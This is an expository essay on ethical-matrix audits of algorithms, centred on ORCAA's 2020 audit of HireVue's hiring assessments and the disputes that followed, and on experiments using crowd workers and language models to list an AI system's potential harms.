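| Left out | Likely source of the fault | A test |
|---|---|---|
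| People | Mostly how auditors fill in the grid | Interview more members of each group separately and count the new concerns |
| Power | Mostly who fills in the grid | Have the client, an outside auditor and affected people each draw a grid for the same system, then compare the rows |
| Combined harms | Mostly the layout | Plant a combined harm in a fictional system and see whether teams find it more often with a grid or a diagram of causes |
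| Harms without a row | Both | Compare old grids with the harms that researchers later documented |
| Refusal | Both | Randomly assign teams a grid for the system alone or grids for the system and an alternative, and count how many advise against building it |

The workshop on genetically modified fish was part of an early attempt at such a comparison, which Kaiser and colleagues published in 2007. Nine experts used a grid with fixed principles, while a mostly lay group could change theirs. The experts complained that they had too little time and wanted a broader range of stakeholders, but all of them said the matrix had helped. The lay group replaced autonomy with dignity and added a row for researchers. Because the workshops differed in both participants and rules, the results cannot show which of these factors explains the different outcomes.

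## A published audit: HireVue's hiring assessments

ORCAA's examination of HireVue, an American company that sells software for video job interviews, is the most fully documented public audit built on an ethical matrix. ORCAA did the work in April and May 2020, and HireVue released the results in January 2021. ORCAA's eight-page *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) sets out the concerns stakeholders raised, the steps HireVue took or promised in response, and the progress of each step.

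HireVue was already under pressure. In November 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company, according to MIT Technology Review's *The AI hiring industry is under scrutiny* (2019). By then, employers had used HireVue's software to assess over a million applicants, partly by how their faces moved.

### One use of one product

ORCAA examined the use of HireVue's pre-built assessments to hire people at the start of their careers, including college students. Candidates answer interview questions on a webcam and play games that measure psychological traits. Algorithms convert the results into scores for eight competencies, such as communication, adaptability and problem solving. The employer ranks candidates by score, invites the highest-ranked to an interview in person and rejects the lowest-ranked, possibly without anyone watching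 their answers. A human reviewer looks at those in between.

ORCAA left out HireVue's custom assessments, which predict an outcome that a particular employer cares about, such as sales or how long recruits stay. For the pre-built assessments, it checked accuracy only by investigating whether the scores matched those that trained human reviewers or psychological tests would have given, within the rules on fair hiring. It concluded that they did. This doesn't show whether high scorers do the job better. If the human reviewers underrate quiet people, an algorithm that closely matches their scores will too.

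ORCAA interviewed data scientists, workplace psychologists, lawyers and product staff at HireVue. It also interviewed one of HireVue's clients, a researcher on AI fairness, and three organisations representing candidates: Integrate Advisors for neuro-atypical candidates, and Jopwell and re:work for minority candidates. Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that ORCAA also interviewed job candidates, but ORCAA's own list of interviewees includes none. The list also includes no organisation for older people or people with physical disabilities, although age and disability both came up as concerns.

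ORCAA then put the stakeholders and their concerns on a grid and discussed it with HireVue. To choose priorities, they asked which concerns would threaten the algorithm's ability to work at all or be a "dealbreaker" for some stakeholder. Asking this protects small groups better than averaging across stakeholders would, because one group's dealbreaker is enough to make a concern a priority. But ORCAA and HireVue answered the question themselves, so a candidate's dealbreaker counted only if the two companies recognised it as one.

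### Four concerns, twenty entries

Four areas of concern came out of this discussion, and each got its own task list. The lists contain 20 entries in all.

| Concern | Done before the audit | Begun before the audit | Done since | In progress | Planned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores may differ between demographic groups | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| The content or format may not work for some people | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
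| Some people cannot or will not take the assessment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Candidates may not understand what it measures | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Six of the 20 steps predate the audit, so the audit cannot have caused HireVue to start them. Ten were still unfinished seven months after the audit ended. HireVue completed the other four in between. For these four, it changed how it handled very short answers, made scores less sensitive to word choice (so that "soda" and "pop" count the same), added clearer instructions, and gave students free practice assessments through college careers centres and historically black colleges.

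HireVue completed no new work on biased scores, which ORCAA called a key fairness risk. Two of the three open entries on this risk concerned accents. HireVue had compared native and non-native English speakers but had not yet studied regional accents, and it was working with its transcription supplier to learn how accents affected scores. The third entry was a journal article about HireVue's method for removing bias, which counts as one entry just as a change to the algorithm would.

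The published lists have no deadlines, and ORCAA relied on HireVue to report the status of every step. At least one status is doubtful. ORCAA marked as "planned" an instruction telling candidates to ask the employer about accommodations, but according to the explanation beside it, HireVue had already made the change.

The interviews raised a problem that the usual fairness test would have missed, which is that some groups may be more likely to drop out before finishing an assessment. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups start an assessment, 900 from the first group and 600 from the second finish it, and half of those who finish pass. The adverse impact ratio is 1 among finishers, meaning both groups pass at the same rate, but it is 300 divided by 450, or 0.67, among everyone who started. HireVue looked at its past data and found "suggestive evidence" that some groups were more likely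 to give up partway. It could not tell from that data who had been put off before starting, so it planned a survey of job seekers.

### What happened to the short answers

HireVue's system sent video answers to a human reviewer instead of the algorithm when they had too little content to score, for example because they were inaudible or very short. The company called this practice thresholding, and it affected about 5 per cent of videos.

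An analysis of these videos, prompted by the audit, found that the rate differed between ethnic groups. A key cause was that minority candidates more often gave short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers for the algorithm to score them accurately, then let the algorithm score them. ORCAA listed this step as done and reported that it closed the gap in thresholding rates.

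This may not have helped the candidates. HireVue had introduced thresholding because people worried that algorithmic scoring of answers with little content could disadvantage some groups. So the change removed a safeguard from short answers, which minority candidates were more likely to give. ORCAA published no figures for how these candidates scored before or after the change.

An invented example shows why those figures matter. Suppose each group has 1,000 candidates, and HireVue used to send 30 people from group A and 70 from group B to a human reviewer. Half of the other candidates pass. The reviewers pass 30 per cent of the people sent to them, whereas the algorithm would pass only 10 per cent of them.

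| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a human reviewer, before | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Sent to a human reviewer, after | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Candidates who pass, before | 494 | 486 | 8 |
| Candidates who pass, after | 488 | 472 | 16 |

The gap in human review disappears while the gap in passes doubles. If the reviewers were harsher than the algorithm, the change would instead help group B. The algorithm was built to predict trained reviewers' judgments, so the two may have agreed closely. In that case, little changed except that HireVue saved reviewers' time.

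In a neighbouring entry, stakeholders worried that software analysing faces would flag candidates with head or face coverings for human review, and ORCAA wrote that it was unclear whether this would help or hurt those candidates' chances. The same uncertainty applies to short answers. HireVue was considering a follow-up question such as "Could you say more?", which would let candidates improve the answer itself, but had not yet added one.

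### When HireVue withholds an assessment

Before the audit, HireVue had a rule for deciding whether an assessment was too biased to release. The rule requires evidence both that the gap between groups is large enough to matter in practice and that it is unlikely to be due to chance. HireVue tests for chance with a z-test, which compares two pass rates, at the 5 per cent level.

HireVue first measures the size of the gap with the adverse impact ratio. A ratio above 0.8 counts as no evidence of a practical problem if there are at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall. A ratio below 0.8 is inconclusive if the sample is small. It is also inconclusive if it is only slightly below 0.8, the odds ratio (which compares the groups' odds of passing) is between 0.7 and 1.4, and Cohen's h (a standardised difference between two percentages) is under 0.2. Anything else counts as evidence of a practical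 problem.

HireVue does not release an assessment that fails both tests. If the evidence is partial or inconclusive, HireVue recommends that employers not use the assessment to disqualify anyone. It also monitors the gap, tries to reduce it, or collects more data. The pass rates below are invented.

| Candidates and pass rates | Adverse impact ratio | Statistically significant? | What HireVue would do |
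|---|---|---|---|
| 500 men, 50%; 500 women, 38% | 0.76 | Yes | Withhold it |
| 10,000 men, 50%; 10,000 women, 42% | 0.84 | Yes | Release it with the recommendation |
| 260 white candidates, 50%; 40 black candidates, 35% | 0.70 | No | Release it with the recommendation |
| 10,000 men, 10%; 10,000 women, 7.8% | 0.78 | Yes | Release it with the recommendation |

The last case fails the four-fifths rule on a very large sample, and chance is not a plausible explanation. Although 220 fewer women than men pass, HireVue could call the evidence inconclusive because the ratio of pass rates (0.78) is only slightly below 0.8, the odds ratio is 0.76 and Cohen's h is 0.08.

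The rule is better than Colorado's draft test for life insurers in one respect, because HireVue has to warn the employer, whereas an insurer could have stopped as soon as it passed either test. But the warning is only advice. Rejecting the lowest-ranked candidates was the normal procedure in the use case that ORCAA audited, and the report has no information on how often HireVue gave this advice or whether employers followed it.

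HireVue has a similar double condition for proxies, variables that stand in for race, gender or age. It drops a variable only if it is both highly correlated with one of these and not very predictive of the job-related outcome. A strong proxy that predicts well can therefore stay in the model. Keeping it may be defensible, but this raises the same dispute over legitimate factors as the use of credit scores in lending, and ORCAA's report does not examine that dispute.

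### "Work as advertised"

ORCAA wrote that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", referring to the pre-built ones. In the press release, HireVue (2021) quoted this sentence but replaced "the" with "[HireVue]", so the finding seemed to cover everything the company sold. The next sentence of the release mentioned an assessment for early-career candidates but called it "a representative use case", although ORCAA had written that it was not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business.

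*The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (Low, 2021) reposts a Fast Company article in which Alex Engler, a data scientist at the Brookings Institution, criticised the release. Engler said that HireVue had used a partial quotation to suggest that ORCAA had cleared its assessments in general. He pointed out that the audit did not cover the most criticised products, which analysed faces or predicted employees' performance. He could not quote the report to prove his point, because HireVue let people download it only if they agreed not to share it.

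In VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*, HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, denied that the company had mischaracterised the audit. Zuloaga defended the download terms in TechTarget's *Why algorithmic auditing can't fully cope with AI bias in hiring*, saying anyone could read the report but HireVue did not want people to quote it "haphazardly". His defence is hard to accept from a company that had just quoted the report in the way Engler described. But ORCAA made the misuse easier by writing the quotable sentence itself and by ending the report with praise for HireVue's choice to be audited, which it called evidence that the company cared about fairness.

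Critics also thought the audit too narrow. Engler understood from the report that ORCAA had proposed a broader examination. Zuloaga disputed this, telling The Markup that HireVue was open to any kind of audit, that ORCAA asked to focus on a single use case, and that the two chose it together. Jacob Appel of ORCAA defended the narrow scope, telling TechTarget that ORCAA wanted a case it could explore exhaustively and that the answer to a narrow audit might be more audits of other contexts. The narrow scope is not a sign of bad faith, since ORCAA builds every matrix around one use case. But HireVue had a say in which case ORCAA examined, and ORCAA never made a matrix for the custom assessments, where an employer's own past judgements can enter the model.

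The weakest part of the audit is the evidence behind "work as advertised". In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Engler argued that ORCAA had read HireVue's documents and talked to people but had not analysed its data or tested its models. He thought that under proper standards the work might count as a case study or review instead of an audit. He contrasted it with the Pymetrics audit, in which university researchers examined data and source code for seven models. Frida Polli, head of HireVue's competitor Pymetrics, told TechTarget that HireVue had answered ORCAA's questions and "nobody confirmed anything".

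HireVue replied that it had not limited ORCAA's access and that the code was not what mattered. It has a point about the code. Polli herself compared bias testing to an emissions test, which measures the exhaust and requires no knowledge of the engine. By that standard, ORCAA needed each group's pass rates so that it could recalculate the adverse impact ratios itself. Its report contains no such calculation, and the only pass rates in it, 70 and 75 per cent, are from a made-up example that explains the formula.

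Money may have affected how critical ORCAA was. Engler argued that an auditor who depends on clients' fees has little reason to be as critical as necessary, and that an audit involves enough subjective choices for the auditor to favour the client. He wanted clients to pay before they saw the results and to have no other financial ties to the auditor. HireVue announced in the same press release that it would keep working with ORCAA to improve HireVue's products. This does not show that ORCAA softened any finding, but outsiders cannot check because ORCAA did not publish the matrix. They can see the four concerns that became priorities, but not the cell colours or the concerns that ORCAA and HireVue judged less serious.

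### Facial analysis and the question of cause

Many people credited the audit with ending HireVue's use of facial analysis. Kahn (2021) mentioned both in his headline, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, and Appel (2021), in *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*, referred readers to a Wired article about both. HireVue had announced the audit and the end of facial analysis on the same day.

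HireVue stopped building facial analysis into new assessments early in 2020. ORCAA recorded that the phase-out had begun before its audit, so the dates do not support crediting the audit with the change. HireVue also called the decision independent of the audit. Parker told VentureBeat that it followed negative news coverage and an internal assessment that the benefit did not justify the concern. Engler added that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, an adviser on AI fairness, had resigned in 2019 because HireVue resisted dropping video analysis.

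The benefit was small. Zuloaga told Kahn that nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25 per cent to a model's predictive power, and 4 per cent for jobs with a lot of customer contact. VentureBeat reported that a HireVue executive had said in 2019 that 10 to 30 per cent of competency scores could be tied to facial analysis. Both statements could be true, since a feature can change a score considerably without making it more accurate. If both are, candidates' faces affected their chances with almost no gain to employers.

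The audit also did not clearly speed up the phase-out of facial features. HireVue removed them from older models only when each model came up for its annual review, so in January 2021 some employers were still using models that included them.

The short answers are the best evidence that the audit changed something. ORCAA wrote that the audit prompted the analysis, the analysis found a disparity, and HireVue changed its system within seven months. Zuloaga also told Kahn that the audit had highlighted that some groups might be less comfortable with a machine judging their interviews, which could bias HireVue's data.

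One case isn't enough to establish how often that happens, or whether HireVue would have found the disparity anyway. The company faced a complaint to a federal regulator and a great deal of bad press, and there was no similar unaudited company to compare it with. It is also unclear whether the grid added anything to the interviews, since ORCAA might have produced the same task lists by writing down what people told it.

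### A deaf applicant's complaint

In 2021 Parker told TechTarget that HireVue would stop analysing tone of voice because customers had raised concerns and the feature no longer had predictive value. HireVue (2023) later announced that DCI Consulting Group would test its algorithms for bias by race, gender and combinations of the two, as a New York City law on hiring software required. The required tests did not cover disability.

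In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint against HireVue and the financial software company Intuit with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), an Intuit employee identified as D.K., who is Deaf and Indigenous, applied for promotion to seasonal manager in 2024. She had spent three tax seasons in the job one level below, helping a team of about 400 tax associates, and had earned a bonus every year.

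Intuit asked her to complete a HireVue video interview. She requested captions typed by a person, but Intuit told her that HireVue's software had subtitles she could turn on. She alleges that there was no such option and that she had to rely on a web browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes. Intuit rejected her, and she later received an email with advice to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

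The ACLU also alleges that HireVue's speech recognition probably transcribed her speech incorrectly. It cites a study in which several such systems got about half the words wrong when deaf and hard-of-hearing people spoke. HireVue's chief executive, by then Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint had no merit because Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit also rejected the allegations and said it gave all candidates reasonable accommodations. D.K. inferred from the email's return address and generic wording that HireVue's software had generated the feedback.

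If Friedman is right, the claim about biased scoring largely fails, but the claim about captions remains because a deaf candidate needs to know the question regardless of whether a person or an algorithm judges the answer. Public Justice, a legal group that also represents D.K., listed no outcome on its case page, *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, as of November 2025.

The complaint bears on what ORCAA's audit left unfinished, but it does not prove that the audit failed. It concerns an internal promotion four years later, whereas ORCAA had examined assessments for people starting their careers. Stakeholders in 2020 had worried about candidates with speech disorders, and HireVue's two studies of accents were still in progress when ORCAA wrote its report. The report contains nothing about deaf candidates or captions. A row for deaf candidates in the matrix would have immediately raised the questions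 of whether they could follow the interviewer and whether the software could understand their speech.

The step on accommodations also depended on employers. HireVue's instructions were to refer candidates to the employer's diversity team, which could arrange whatever it thought appropriate. D.K. alleges that Intuit's invitation gave only an address for technical support, and that she knew how to request captions because she already worked there. An outside applicant might not have known whom to ask. Confirming that HireVue had completed the step would not have shown whether Intuit's applicants could get accommodations.

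Another problem, biometric privacy, fell outside the four concerns. In 2026 HireVue agreed to a $3.75 million settlement over it, according to Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026). The settlement covers Illinois residents who completed a HireVue video interview between January 2017 and June 2026, and the site estimates that each could claim about $150. Illinois law requires companies to get consent before they collect biometric data such as face scans. The settlement does not establish that HireVue broke this law.

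ORCAA's audit covered fairness and bias, and its report mentions only "minor concerns" about data security, such as hackers leaking candidates' videos. ORCAA accepted HireVue's assurances about security because it lacked expertise in the field. An ethical matrix with open columns has room for the separate question of whether candidates agreed to the collection of their data, but the decision to audit only for fairness and bias may have excluded it.

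### Why there is so little to compare it with

Very few audits built on a matrix are public. By the end of 2020, ORCAA said it had completed audits for public agencies and in hiring, insurance, and housing and hospitality. But The Markup reported in 2021 that nondisclosure agreements almost always cover audit reports. ORCAA's matrices for the Tessa chatbot and the COMPAS risk score are illustrations that had no client and list no repairs. Colorado's insurance regulator used a matrix to plan industry rules, not to audit a company's product.

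Many companies avoid audits. O'Neil told The Markup that she most often loses work because lawyers fear what she might find. If an audit reveals a problem that the company cannot fix, the company can no longer claim ignorance. Companies that hire an auditor have little reason to publish a bad result, so the few public reports are probably more favourable than audits in general.

Appel blamed the lack of legal requirements for the trouble over HireVue's publicity. He suggested to VentureBeat that companies should have to disclose audit reports, as listed companies disclose their accounts, and that the public should have a period to comment on algorithms. Disclosure would be more useful if it included the matrix and if someone other than the client later checked which planned steps had happened.

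## Experiments in filling the matrix with crowds and language models

Because there are few public audits to study, researchers have tested the ethical matrix mostly on imaginary systems. They ask crowd workers, students or a language model to fill in the cells. This costs far less than interviewing someone from every affected group, and it lets researchers compare different ways of finding harms. The experiments mainly measure how many harms people or models can list and whether those harms sound plausible, but a long, plausible list can still omit harms that later occur.

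### A vignette for every cell

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, presented a tool that several later experiments build on. A user describes an AI system and what an organisation does with its output. The tool then fills in a matrix in four steps:

1. GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, proposes stakeholders for the rows.
2. The user chooses ways in which the system could misbehave, which become the columns.
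3. The tool writes a vignette for each cell, a short fictional scenario in which that stakeholder experiences that misbehaviour.
4. Crowd workers and GPT-3 complete the vignette by describing the harm to the stakeholder.

The experiment used 16 columns, one for each combination of four binary choices: whether the system makes a false positive or a false negative, whether it does so once or repeatedly, whether the mistake is egregious or of no stated severity, and whether the vignette names a type of harm, such as financial strain, or leaves it open. For example, one vignette asks readers to imagine being an applicant whom hiring software wrongly rejects and to finish a sentence beginning "you may be harmed because".

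Buçinca and colleagues tried this on five imaginary systems, which screened job applicants, assessed loan applications, diagnosed disease, removed toxic posts from social media and looked for toxic language in employees' emails. Each vignette was completed by three crowd workers and three times by GPT-3. The researchers rejected about 40 per cent of the crowd's answers as careless and asked for new ones. In total, GPT-3 and 98 crowd workers produced 4,113 descriptions of harm.

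The researchers gave GPT-3 a lot of help. They wrote the rows for the hiring system by hand, showed them to GPT-3 as an example, and edited the rows it proposed for the other four systems. They also wrote a few sample harms for each system. One professional who later reviewed the results praised the hiring matrix for including other applicants and the applicant's family, but those rows came from the researchers. Another said they would have forgotten the human moderators who review social media posts. That row is better evidence that the tool is useful, because GPT-3 drafted the list it came from.

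The researchers judged 93 per cent of the descriptions meaningful, in that they made sense, described a real harm and fitted the system. The harms also varied sensibly between systems. Those described for hiring and loan systems were mostly lost opportunities and resources, while those for disease diagnosis included more cases of poor service.

Respondents more often described groups being demeaned or stereotyped when the software missed toxic language, and lost jobs or opportunities when it wrongly accused someone. This supports O'Neil's practice of giving false positives and false negatives separate columns, although the difference between the two error types was not significant for loans. Whether the system made a mistake once or repeatedly had no significant effect, possibly because some vignettes marked the difference only by changing "a post" to "posts".

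Small omissions could also change the answers greatly. In trials, when a vignette left out what happened after the software flagged an email, both the crowd and GPT-3 described ways to misuse the system instead of the consequences of its errors. The researchers therefore added to the vignette that the system would notify the employee's manager.

### What a crowd adds to a model

GPT-3 wrote more than the crowd about poor service, lost opportunities and damage to well-being, and less about legal trouble, damaged reputations and demeaning portrayals of social groups. The difference was significant for every system except the hiring system. Buçinca and colleagues also counted how many kinds of harm each source found for the average stakeholder.

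| System | Crowd alone | GPT-3 alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic emails | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Social media posts | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Disease diagnosis | 8.2 | 7.6 | 11.0 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
| Loans | 9.0 | 10.3 | 13.7 |

They concluded that the combination was more comprehensive than either source alone, but the comparison favours the combination, which had twice as many answers to draw on. Six crowd workers would probably have found more kinds of harm than three. A fairer test would compare six answers from the crowd, six from GPT-3, and a combination of three from each.

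Adding more people helps only up to a point. *Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) collected ratings of algorithms from a database of those used by American government bodies. Five workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated whether each algorithm could harm society and explained why. Removing explanations that did not justify the rating left 2,560 explanations for 745 algorithms. A program that groups texts by topic found four kinds of content: whether the effects were good or bad, which area of society they touched, abstract types of impact, and concerns about algorithms such as privacy and bias.

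Each additional rater, up to five, increased the variety of topics on average, but the gains began to level off. This suggests that a handful of crowd workers can find most of the topics that crowd workers would raise, but it doesn't show that a handful of people is enough in general. Buçinca and colleagues warn that crowd workers are disproportionately young and white, so a sixth worker may add much less than one person from an affected group would.

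### From thinking up harms to reading them

Nine professionals with experience of responsible AI, seven of them from one large technology company, each brainstormed harms for one of the systems and then browsed the list that the tool had produced. All nine found sensible harms on the list that they thought they would have missed.

Several also saw it as a drawback that the tool replaces the work of thinking up harms with the work of reviewing them. The experiment produced about 820 descriptions per system. Reading one system's list at 30 seconds per description would take almost seven hours, not counting the time needed to decide what to do about the harms. One professional wanted the tool to rate severity, while another asked whose values such a rating would reflect.

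Buçinca and colleagues were wary of automating that judgement. They recommended that teams list harms themselves first and then use the tool as a check, partly because a team could otherwise paste the output into an impact assessment without thinking.

In *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment*, Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024) asked a language model to rate the severity and likelihood of harms. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt the tool with a newer model, GPT-3.5, and no crowd. The model rated almost every harm as both severe and likely. Such ratings are useless for setting priorities, as a matrix would be if every cell were red.

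The rebuilt tool did better at describing harms. The researchers judged 93.7 per cent of its cells meaningful, about the same as in the original experiment, but this excludes the 9 per cent of cells whose vignettes made no sense. Counting those as failures lowers the figure to about 85 per cent. False positives and false negatives led to significantly different harms only for social media posts, so the earlier finding about types of error may depend on the model, the prompts or the crowd.

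Zhang and colleagues also wanted to help organisations with the fundamental rights assessments that the EU AI Act requires, so they used the model to identify the human rights affected by each harm. Only 58 per cent of its answers were meaningful. In one, the model listed discrimination against job candidates as a violation of the hiring manager's own right to non-discrimination. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but an organisation without a lawyer might not notice the rest.

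### Voting on what goes in a cell

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, avoided long lists of free-text answers by using multiple choice. Respondents read a vignette and picked at most two harms from a published list. The columns were five kinds of bias that can arise while people build or use a system:

- Representation bias: the training data leave out part of the population.
- Measurement bias: the system relies on a poor proxy for what it is supposed to measure.
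- Algorithmic bias: design choices cause more errors for some groups.
- Evaluation bias: unrepresentative test data hide the system's faults.
- Deployment bias: people use the system in a way its designers did not intend.

The study covered disease diagnosis and hiring, with four rows each. For diagnosis, these were patients, marginalised groups of patients, developers and the healthcare institution. GPT-4 drafted the vignettes. The respondents were 251 students at two European universities, mostly in computer science and similar subjects. Each attended an hour's lecture on bias and harm and then judged two vignettes. GPT-4 also judged every vignette, but each received about 16 responses, so GPT-4's vote had little influence on any cell.

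A harm goes into a cell if at least half of the respondents chose it. If no harm reaches half, the most popular one goes in, along with any others within five percentage points of it. The resulting row for patients is shown below.

| Type of bias | Harms in the cell |
|---|---|
| Representation | Worse health and well-being (60%); lost opportunity (53%) |
| Measurement | Worse health and well-being (63%) |
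| Algorithmic | Worse health and well-being (80%) |
| Evaluation | Worse health and well-being (56%); lost opportunity (56%); loss of service (50%) |
| Deployment | Worse health and well-being (47%); alienation (42%) |

The rule can treat similar levels of support very differently. Alienation is in the cell for deployment bias, where 42 per cent chose it, but not in the cell for algorithmic bias, where 40 per cent did. It was left out only because at least half chose another harm for algorithmic bias. A majority rule also tends to remove rare but grave harms, especially when respondents have only two choices. Tantalaki and colleagues therefore published the full counts too.

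Worse health appears in every cell of the row, so it does not help a developer who wants to know what a particular bias causes. For this, the researchers made a second matrix using a chi-square test, which compares the votes in each cell with the number expected if the type of bias made no difference:

expected votes = votes for that bias × votes for that harm ÷ all votes

χ² = the sum, over all cells, of (actual votes − expected votes)² ÷ expected votes

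Suppose respondents cast 40 votes on representation bias, 30 for stereotyping and 10 for alienation. They also cast 40 votes on evaluation bias, 20 for each harm. Stereotyping has 50 of the 80 votes, so the expected split for each bias is 25 to 15. Each cell differs from its expected count by 5 votes, so χ² is 25/25 + 25/15 + 25/25 + 25/15 ≈ 5.33, and the p-value is about 0.02.

Tantalaki and colleagues ran the test once for each stakeholder in each domain, with these p-values:

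| Stakeholder | Disease diagnosis | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Patient or applicant | 0.072 | 0.073 |
| Marginalised groups | 0.001 | 0.097 |
| Developer | 0.125 | 0.074 |
| Institution or company | 0.630 | 0.408 |

Only the result for marginalised groups of patients is significant at the usual 0.05 level. The researchers used 0.10 as a screening level, which five of the eight results pass. Chance alone would produce about one such result in eight tests, so the five are probably not all due to chance. But the p-values are unreliable. The 167 votes about patients were spread over 45 combinations of bias and harm, an average of fewer than four each, and the test works poorly with such small numbers. It also assumes that votes are independent, although one student could cast several. Tantalaki and colleagues call results near the screening level tentative.

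For the five stakeholders that passed, they then looked for individual harms that respondents chose unusually often for a particular bias. They highlighted 23 of 205 combinations. About ten would meet their cut-off by chance even if the type of bias made no difference.

The second matrix can highlight a harm that is neither common nor serious. For developers of hiring software, it highlights technology-facilitated violence as a result of representation bias. Only 12 per cent of respondents, about two people, chose this harm, and the researchers concede that some respondents chose it when the vignette depicted no violence. The matrix does not highlight worse health for patients under any bias, because respondents chose it for all of them. An auditor who used only this matrix would therefore miss the most obvious danger of a faulty diagnosis.

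The list of harms also restricted the answers. It did not include damage to reputation, which the crowd in the earlier experiment had often mentioned. Respondents instead chose worse "health and well-being" for the healthcare institution up to 68 per cent of the time, which the researchers interpreted as harm to its reputation. The researchers also removed harms to society as a whole from the list because these were too diffuse to trace to a particular design decision.

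### Learning to find harms

A tool for finding harms might be more useful if using it also made people better at finding them on their own. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested for this effect in *FARSIGHT* with 42 Google employees who write prompts, the instructions that turn a general language model into an application such as a translator. Their tool, Farsight, appears beside the prompt as someone writes it. It shows news reports about related AI failures and a diagram that branches from possible uses of the application to stakeholders and then to harms. A language model generates the branches, and the user can edit them.

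The employees first had up to ten minutes to list the harms of an email summariser on their own. They then examined a program for detecting toxic text, using either Farsight, a simpler version of it, or a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice on harms with a published list of them. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again on their own.

| Tool used in between | Employees | Average change in harms listed unaided |
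|---|---|---|
| Farsight | 14 | +2.42 |
| Simpler version | 14 | +3.00 |
| Written guide | 14 | −0.14 |

Practice probably does not explain the gains, because the employees with the written guide had just as much. The researchers tested each group's improvement separately and did not test the difference between groups, but that difference is large. Employees also listed about four more harms while using the tools than while using the guide.

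The employees also changed how they searched. At first, most started from technical failures, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more started from who would use the application and for what. Those who had used the full version of Farsight were especially likely to consider people who never use the application, and considering such people is much of the purpose of an ethical matrix.

It is less clear whether the extra harms were worth finding. Seven raters, including four of the study's authors, judged how likely and how severe the harms were, with three rating each harm. The average ratings did not change significantly, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the longer lists were of the same quality. But the raters hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. With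 ratings this inconsistent, the study could easily have missed a real difference in quality.

This is also a problem for ORCAA's colours, which depend on the same two judgements. ORCAA's auditors have interviews and sometimes data, whereas these raters had a one-line description and some context, so auditors may agree more often. Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a harm. When the tool suggested that pupils without access to a maths tutoring app might feel left behind, some employees thought this important, and others objected that an app cannot harm people by being absent.

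### Starting from past incidents

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that compares a new product with 2,034 past incidents and controversies from a public database and recommends the most relevant ones. The tool looks for similar descriptions and for shared features, such as the technology, industry and intended users. For an email marketing product, it recommended a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write phishing emails that could get past spam filters. A simpler program that compared only descriptions instead recommended a case in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

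GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, compared the two programs' recommendations without being told which was which. It picked the new tool's recommendation in 212 of 246 cases, or 86 per cent. For 150 products from the following 20 months, the figure was 85 per cent.

However, the researchers had also trained the tool on relevance scores from GPT-4o, and a tool that has learned to imitate those scores should do well when GPT-4o is used to evaluate it. One author checked 50 comparisons and agreed with GPT-4o on 86 per cent of them, which is reassuring, but nobody outside the team did the same check.

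Tang and colleagues also asked 21 people with experience of AI to draw up a plan for assessing a product's risks, use the tool, and revise the plan. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the survey, including completeness and clarity. The study had no comparison group, so the higher ratings may have come from having a second attempt.

They also mentioned things the tool had left out, such as vulnerable groups, national laws and existing safeguards. Based on these comments, they added 13 features, and GPT-4o then preferred the tool's choice 91 per cent of the time. But the researchers had also changed GPT-4o's judging criteria, so the increase does not show that the new features helped.

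A more basic limit of the test on later products is that nobody checked whether any of the 150 products went on to cause the kind of harm the tool had warned about. The test shows only that GPT-4o still rated the recommendations favorably when the products were new.

### The missing answer key

None of these studies compared its list of harms with the harms that later occurred. They judged the lists by whether researchers found the harms sensible, respondents agreed on them or a language model rated them relevant. Such judgements can be wrong about which harms will happen. Better language models would not solve this problem, since they could make the lists longer and more convincing without making them more accurate.

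The overlap between two lists of harms can be used to estimate roughly how many harms both have missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in the next. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment on toxic emails, the crowd found 13.7 kinds of harm per stakeholder and GPT-3 found 14.1, with about 8.6 in common. If the two searches were independent, the total would be about 13.7 × 14.1 ÷ 8.6, or 22, three more than they found together. But GPT-3 was trained on human writing, so it probably misses many of the same harms as people do, which would make the true total higher. The method also can't be used to identify the missing harms or determine whether they would happen.

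Databases of past incidents could supply an answer key. Unlike ORCAA's sketch for the Tessa chatbot, a proper test would hide the outcome from the people making the predictions:

1. Choose perhaps 60 systems with well-documented harms, and describe each using only information from before its release, without its name.
2. Have two researchers list the documented harms before anyone makes a prediction, recording who suffered each harm and how.
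3. Randomly assign teams to list harms with a blank page, a matrix, or a matrix that a language model fills in, and ask for the ten most important as well as the full list.
4. Have judges who do not know which method produced a list decide whether it contains each documented harm.

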